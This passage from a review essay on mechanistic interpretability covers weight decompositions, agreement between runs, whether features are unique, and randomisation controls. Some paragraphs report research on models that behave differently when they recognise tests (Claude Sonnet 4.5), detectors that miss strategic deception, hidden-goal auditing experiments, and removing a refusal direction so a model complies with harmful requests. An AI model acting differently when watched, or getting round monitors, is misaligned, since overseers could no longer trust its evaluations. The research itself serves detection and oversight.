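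This may understate what VPD can do, because Cao and colleagues used the same penalties for all three models, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues recommend tuning them for each one. But a version with an extra training term that adjusted its sparsity automatically scored only 25 and 24 per cent on the two larger models.

Cao and colleagues argue that a weight matrix can be decomposed in too many ways for the weights alone to identify the useful one. Their own method ties each piece to a feature of the activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output. It scored between 57 and 68 per cent on the three models. They then compared the pieces with features from a separately trained SAE. A judge rated how similar in meaning each piece was to the feature it affected most, from 1 (different) to 3 (similar). The ratings exceeded those for random pairs by 1.02 for GPT-2 small, 0.30 for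 Gemma and 0.61 for Qwen. Weights and activations can therefore yield parts with related meanings, although this method builds in some of the agreement by learning both together.

The method achieves this by not requiring its pieces to add up to the original weights. Cao and colleagues dropped that requirement because they found that enforcing it had mixed or harmful effects. They also show that a transcoder counts as a parameter decomposition under their definition, since each latent's encoder weights give the direction it reads and its decoder weights give the direction it writes. So the boundary between decomposing weights and decomposing activations depends on which requirements a researcher keeps.

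In GPT-2 small, they recovered a finer version of a familiar explanation. Among 442,368 pieces from all 72 matrices, they found some that matched the known roles of heads in the Mary and John circuit. Head 6 of layer 8 helps suppress the repeated name, and removing one query piece and one key piece from it largely eliminated the attention pattern it uses to do so. Some pieces were coarser than expected, including one that responded to any token after a name, when they had looked for a more specific signal such as "the token after John".

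### What the researcher still chooses

The number of available pieces seems to matter least. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number, and each run used between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of active transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't split mechanisms just because more pieces are available.

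A second check of splitting is less convincing. Only 2.7 per cent of the pieces in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57 per cent of the latents in a small transcoder matched against a large one. But a piece with no match also counts as unsplit, and VPD pieces generally matched poorly between runs.

The balance between the requirements matters more. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey acknowledge that the requirements can conflict, so the researcher has to decide how to weight them. In VPD, too strong a penalty on importance ruins the reconstruction, and too weak a penalty leaves too many pieces active. Limiting pieces to rank one is also a choice. It requires the output to be preserved when either half of a rank-two mechanism is removed alone, even if the network always uses the two together.

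The groups depend on the measure used to decide which pieces belong together, as well as on α. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner kept the pieces fixed and changed only this measure. Mayner had predicted that a measure based on how pieces affect the output would best recover the known mechanisms of a toy network, but grouping pieces that are important on the same inputs worked better. Bushnaq and colleagues also group by shared importance, but only at the same token position, so they can miss a mechanism whose parts act at different positions. They did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups in their analyses.

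The training data determines which mechanisms can appear in a decomposition. Christensen and Smith warn that when the data exercises only a small part of a model, training can create a new computation in the unused pieces. The decomposition would then reproduce the model's output using a circuit that the original model doesn't have.

A researcher can also replace the requirements altogether. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) writes each matrix as a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, which gives units with few incoming and outgoing connections. These units produced compact circuits in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, and one version needed no data beyond the weights. Sparse connections and sparse use are both reasonable standards of simplicity, but they may lead to different parts.

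### Agreement between seeds

Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with five seeds and otherwise identical settings. For each part in one run, they found its highest cosine similarity to any part in another run, then averaged the results. They did the same for transcoders trained on the same model.

| Parts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, directions read | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 |
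| VPD, whole rank-one pieces | 0.28 |
| VPD, pieces grouped into components | 0.32 |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |

Before training, the VPD directions had a similarity of 0.13 and whole pieces had a similarity of 0.01, so the runs agree far more after training than they would by chance. The lists of parts they find still differ a lot, and grouping the pieces hardly improves the agreement.

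The figure of 0.28 makes VPD look worse than it is compared with the transcoders, because the similarity of two rank-one pieces is the similarity of the directions they read times the similarity of the directions they write. Two pieces that match at 0.7 on both score only 0.49. The figures for separate directions, which are a fairer comparison, are well below the 0.81 of ordinary transcoders but slightly above the 0.44 of transcoders trained on the final output.

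Much of the disagreement may therefore come from training on the final output rather than from dividing weights. In the two-neuron network, the tied decompositions differed only in ways that didn't affect the output, so a method that checks only the output can't distinguish between them. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because VPD reproduced the model's hidden activations with an error of 0.41, not much higher than the 0.33 of a run that trained on them directly.

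Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition exists. Networks may learn well because many settings of their weights work, and there may likewise be many equally good and faithful decompositions. They would like different runs to agree on a decomposition, but they consider faithfulness more important.

An average of 0.28 could arise in very different ways, which the published averages can't distinguish. A quarter of the pieces might match almost perfectly while the rest have no counterpart, or every piece might match weakly. The runs might also find the same subspaces but divide them differently, as SAEs sometimes do.

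Decompositions may agree more easily when they target only part of a network's computation. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) look only for the components that process chosen inputs and leave everything else to one large catch-all component. They describe the circuits they recovered from small language models as reproducible.

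## Is there a uniquely correct set of features to find?

Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition, but interpretability researchers often write as if it has one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) quotes surveys of the field containing the phrases "ground truth network features" and "carving neural networks at their joints".

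Williams and colleagues also point out that "feature" can mean a property of the input, such as being in German, or the part of the network that represents this property. Two SAEs might both indicate that a model represents German but assign it different directions. So there could be one correct list of the properties a network represents, even if there is no single correct list of the parts that represent them.

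### Four versions of the claim

The strongest version of the uniqueness claim, that one decomposition is best for every purpose, is false for the linear two-neuron network, whose neurons hold a + b and a − b. A researcher who wants to raise the sum without changing the difference can change one neuron instead of both a and b. But to raise a while keeping b fixed, it is simpler to work with the variables, because only a has to change, whereas both neurons would. Similarly, in practice, the SAE size that worked best for Leask and colleagues depended on the dataset they were classifying.

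A weaker claim is that each stated purpose has one best decomposition. This would be false for any purpose where two substantially different decompositions tied for best. The two nearly separate circuits in GPT-2 small tie if the purpose is only to choose the right name in the Mary and John sentences, but one might be more useful for predicting what happens when someone disables a head.

Mathematicians usually prove a third version, in which the decomposition is unique up to relabelling under stated assumptions. Experiments can show that a network violates those assumptions, but they can't refute a valid proof. Dorrell notes that much of this theory assumes a particular process generated the data.

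Some assumptions are also hard to check, such as the requirement that every set of 2k directions be linearly independent when k latents are active. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that an exact check is so hard that researchers often rely on simpler substitutes. With 16,384 latents, 64 of them active, a direct check would have to cover every set of 128 directions, and there are more than 10^320 such sets. A TopK SAE that reproduced every activation exactly would meet the condition, but real SAEs always leave some error.

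*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves uniqueness without assuming that the researcher knows the number of features. Its theorem identifies the smallest set of features that meets its conditions, one of which limits how many features any input can contain. If the conditions fail, separating the features may be impossible.

The weakest version is that all good decompositions share some structure. Researchers can test this only if they name the structure, because any two accurate decompositions at least reproduce the same outputs. In the linear two-neuron network, every correct two-variable account divides the same plane and predicts the same output for any state in it. Chen, Jin and colleagues found twenty circuits in GPT-2 small, and eleven connections appeared in all of them. The claim that every good circuit contains those eleven connections is testable, because a good circuit missing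 any of them would refute it.

### Realists, pluralists and pragmatists

Realists hold that a network has true units, which current methods find only imperfectly. They can argue that the competing explanations have passed only weak tests. Leo Gao (2025) writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest available tests. Researchers therefore use weaker tests, which many explanations can pass. A stronger test might rule some of them out.

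Gao argues for trying to understand networks fully. That goal doesn't require a unique decomposition, but his evidence of progress helps the realist's case. The 2022 circuit for the Mary and John task used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not explain the MLPs. By late 2025, Gao and his colleagues could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and their circuits passed a slightly stricter test. However, they found these circuits in models they had trained to have sparse connections, and existing models may not contain anything as simple.

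Pluralists hold that different decompositions serve different aims. Williams and colleagues draw on the philosophy of biology, where scientists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is correct. A neuron's firing is a single step in an explanation of a brain circuit, but the opening and closing of ion channels explains the firing itself. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, adds that practical interests determine where such explanations stop. On this view, feature splitting is a problem only for someone who assumes that one level is correct. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

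This is a good argument against a decomposition that is best for every purpose, but it applies less to conflicts at a single scale. Ion channels are parts of a neuron, whereas two SAEs of the same size can have dictionaries where neither nests inside the other. Some effects of dictionary size are also faults. A latent that seems to mean "starts with S" but misses "short" is a poor detector at any level of description. Williams and colleagues accept that some obstacles are real and others come from the explanatory scheme, so a pluralist still has to work out which kind each obstacle is.

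Pragmatists ask only for prediction and control. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why the company's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Its main example is Anthropic's audit of its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. They did not need to know whether it was the only such direction, or exactly what it represented.

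The team also described its own work on SAEs as a warning. It had spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction and sparsity without learning much about whether SAEs gave an interpretable account of activations. It learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built from a few SAE latents would generalize better to unfamiliar data, which they mostly did not.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, object that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. The DeepMind team recognises this danger and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. So even a pragmatist needs to rule out rival explanations, but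 only those that would affect whether the goal is met.

### Explanation as statistical inference

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

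*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since many of its methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights. It proposes treating an explanation as an estimate, with a stated uncertainty. Researchers first specify which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider and how they will measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation is then

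error = average over the questions of D(network's answer, explanation's answer)

Here D measures how far apart two answers are. If the questions are interchange interventions, and D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, the error is 1 minus the IIA.

This framework lets pluralists choose their questions freely, but once they have chosen, it is a matter of fact which explanation has the lowest error. If several tie, the researcher should report all of them. Realists need the same analysis, because they can't claim to have found the true algorithm unless the evidence singles it out.

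A small network shows how a tie can arise and how to break it. Its input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test a circuit, the researcher sets every unit outside it to zero. The table shows the output each circuit predicts.

| Circuit | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, with A set to 1 | X = 0, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (the full network) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
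| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits are perfect on ordinary inputs. Preferring the smallest still leaves two, A alone and B alone, and no reasonable preference can choose between them because the units are interchangeable. Setting one unit at a time rules out both and leaves only the full network. Preferring small circuits would therefore have discarded the only circuit that is correct in both tests.

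Adding questions can only reduce the number of error-free explanations, but it doesn't always leave just one. In the linear two-neuron network, the sum/difference account and the a/b account predict the same output for every state a researcher could create, so no intervention on the layer can distinguish them. To choose between them, the researcher has to restrict which explanations count, for example by requiring one variable per neuron. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts such restrictions but asks researchers to report them as assumptions. Otherwise, a reader may think the network has only one valid explanation when the researcher's restrictions ruled out the others.

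Hu and colleagues put more weight on what stays the same when conditions change. They recommend comparing explanations across training runs, tasks and model sizes, and moving to another level of description if the stable pattern lies there. In studies they cite, the algorithms that circuits carried out stayed fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, although the components changed. They also recommend checking neighbouring levels. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still read information about a task from the remaining population after excluding the neurons that individually responded to the task, so an explanation based only on those neurons would have been incomplete.

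Searching for invariants is a natural way to test whether good decompositions share structure. But an invariant may come from the method rather than the network, as when every SAE run has the same bias towards absorption.

### Does failing to find a unique answer show that none exists?

A search can fail to find a unique decomposition because none exists, because the test is too weak, or because the tool is poor. In the network with two copying units, a weak test left three perfect circuits, but a stronger test left only one. A poor tool can also miss a unique answer, as ordinary TopK SAEs did on the artificial data in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*.

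The linear two-neuron network, by contrast, provably has no unique two-variable account, so better tools would not find one. Nobody has a comparable proof for a language model. Repeated failures to find a unique decomposition of a language model are some evidence that none exists, but that evidence is weak as long as the tools have known faults.

Realists also cannot assume that better tools will eventually produce the same decomposition. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers still have no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Without one, no one can prove whether a network has one such description or several. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also treat it as an open question whether researchers should expect a unique description.

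### Do equally good predictions make two explanations equally true?

Méloux and colleagues compare rival explanations of a network with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions. For a ball of mass 2 on a spring of stiffness 8, Lagrangian mechanics uses position x and velocity v, and starts from kinetic minus potential energy, v² − 4x². Hamiltonian mechanics uses position and momentum p, and starts from the sum of the two energies, p²/4 + 4x². Both give the ball an acceleration of −4x. Since p is always 2v, any statement about the ball's motion in one version translates into the other, and no measurement of that motion could favour either.

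Some explanations of networks are exact translations of each other, as the sum/difference and *a*/*b* accounts of the linear network are. Joshi and colleagues compare such cases to Cartesian and polar coordinates, which describe the same geometry. On the structuralist view they discuss, science discovers the relations that stay the same when the coordinates change, and the choice of coordinates is a matter of convenience. In the linear network, the first neuron holds the sum, and a direction across both neurons holds *a*. These claims conflict only if someone adds to one of them that the network uses no other variables.

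Most rival explanations of networks, however, merely agree on the tests researchers have run so far and are not translations of each other. "Only A produces the output" and "only B produces the output" can fit the same ordinary inputs but predict different results when a researcher sets A to 1. Similarly, a mediator for the carried one and a mediator for the tens digit can both pass the same swaps if the swaps are badly chosen. Equal scores on tested inputs therefore don't make two explanations equally true, because further tests may distinguish them.

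Those further tests are easier to run on a network than on almost anything else scientists study, because a researcher can read every internal state, change it to any value and run the network again. But the researcher still has to work out which tests to run. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that we can know every part of a network and still not understand the whole. The network with two units needed only a couple of interventions, and it was obvious which ones. In a large model, backup pathways may matter only on certain inputs, and there are far too many combinations of parts and inputs to try them all.

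### Uniqueness and completeness

How precisely features must be identified depends on their use, and Joshi and colleagues suggest a minimum for three uses. Sorting inputs into two classes requires knowing the features only up to an invertible linear map, because a flat boundary between the classes stays flat under such a map. Steering a model towards a concept requires knowing only the concept's subspace. Editing one piece of knowledge without disturbing others requires identifying its individual element. The researchers present these minimums as starting points and leave open which weaker guarantees would work in practice.

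Steering or monitoring with one feature therefore doesn't require a unique dictionary. The direction used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was useful even if many others would have worked equally well. A monitor only has to be accurate on the inputs it will receive.

Claims about *the* mechanism require uniqueness, and researchers often make them. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Some papers had shown only that changing a circuit affects the output, but called it "the circuit". The figure is rough because these judgements partly depend on how one reads ordinary verbs such as "encodes".

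Showing that a model lacks some feature or mechanism requires a complete decomposition, one that leaves out nothing relevant. Completeness and uniqueness are independent. Every correct two-variable account of the linear two-neuron network is complete, because its variables together determine the whole layer, but none is unique. Conversely, every training run might recover the same thousand common features and miss the same rare one. The list would be perfectly reproducible, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the model lacks the rare feature.

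Barez and colleagues explain why this matters for safety. Researchers often study a model through a simpler substitute, such as an SAE, that approximates its activations. If they find no circuit for deception in the substitute, the original model may still have one. It may produce the same outputs in a different way, and the mechanism may be in the part that the substitute fails to reproduce. A commenter on Gao's post makes a related objection to the goal of full understanding. Answering a question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure in the model invalidates the answer.

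A failed search can be evidence of absence if researchers know how often the method succeeds. The DeepMind team describes an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who did not know the goal tried to find it. Suppose such tests showed that a method finds 80 per cent of planted goals and produces no false alarms. If a new model had a 10 per cent chance of containing a hidden goal, a failed search would lower that chance to about 2 per cent. But if the method finds only half of the goals that arise naturally, the search would lower the chance only to about 5 per cent. The conclusion depends on how closely the planted goals resemble real ones.

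### Controls for any claim

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes applying the same method to randomised versions of the network. With B such versions, the test is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) ÷ (B + 1)

A small p means random networks rarely match the result. With 20 randomised networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

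The researchers tried this on probes that read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT. In every layer, the probes did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those trained on the random copies. Accuracy above guessing is therefore poor evidence that BERT's training put the information in a layer. The other layers can still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the words and survives random processing.

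The result of the test depends on what is randomised. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained word embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance, and the activations after the random layers explained about 38 per cent. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added some geographical structure beyond that in the embeddings.

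Testing a method on a randomised network can reveal that it would find an explanation in any network, but it can't help researchers choose between two explanations of the trained network. To do that, they need to state the competing explanations and look for interventions where these predict different results. Hu and colleagues recommend specifying the operation a part is supposed to perform, then predicting where and when an intervention on it should have an effect and which quantities should stay the same. A part that influences the output without performing that operation is unlikely to meet all of these predictions.

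Researchers should also hold out some interventions, just as they hold out test inputs. If a researcher trains a direction to make one kind of swap succeed, more swaps of that kind are a weak test. The direction is less likely to pass a new kind of intervention by accident. Sutter and colleagues tried one when they attempted to make the carried one worth 3. The DeepMind team gives a simple example of a prediction about a new intervention. If a model's refusals depend on one direction, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests.

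Many of these controls take little compute, even for large models. A researcher can randomise a single block or rotate the activations at the layer under study without retraining, and can estimate uncertainty by resampling stored activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses for later tests.
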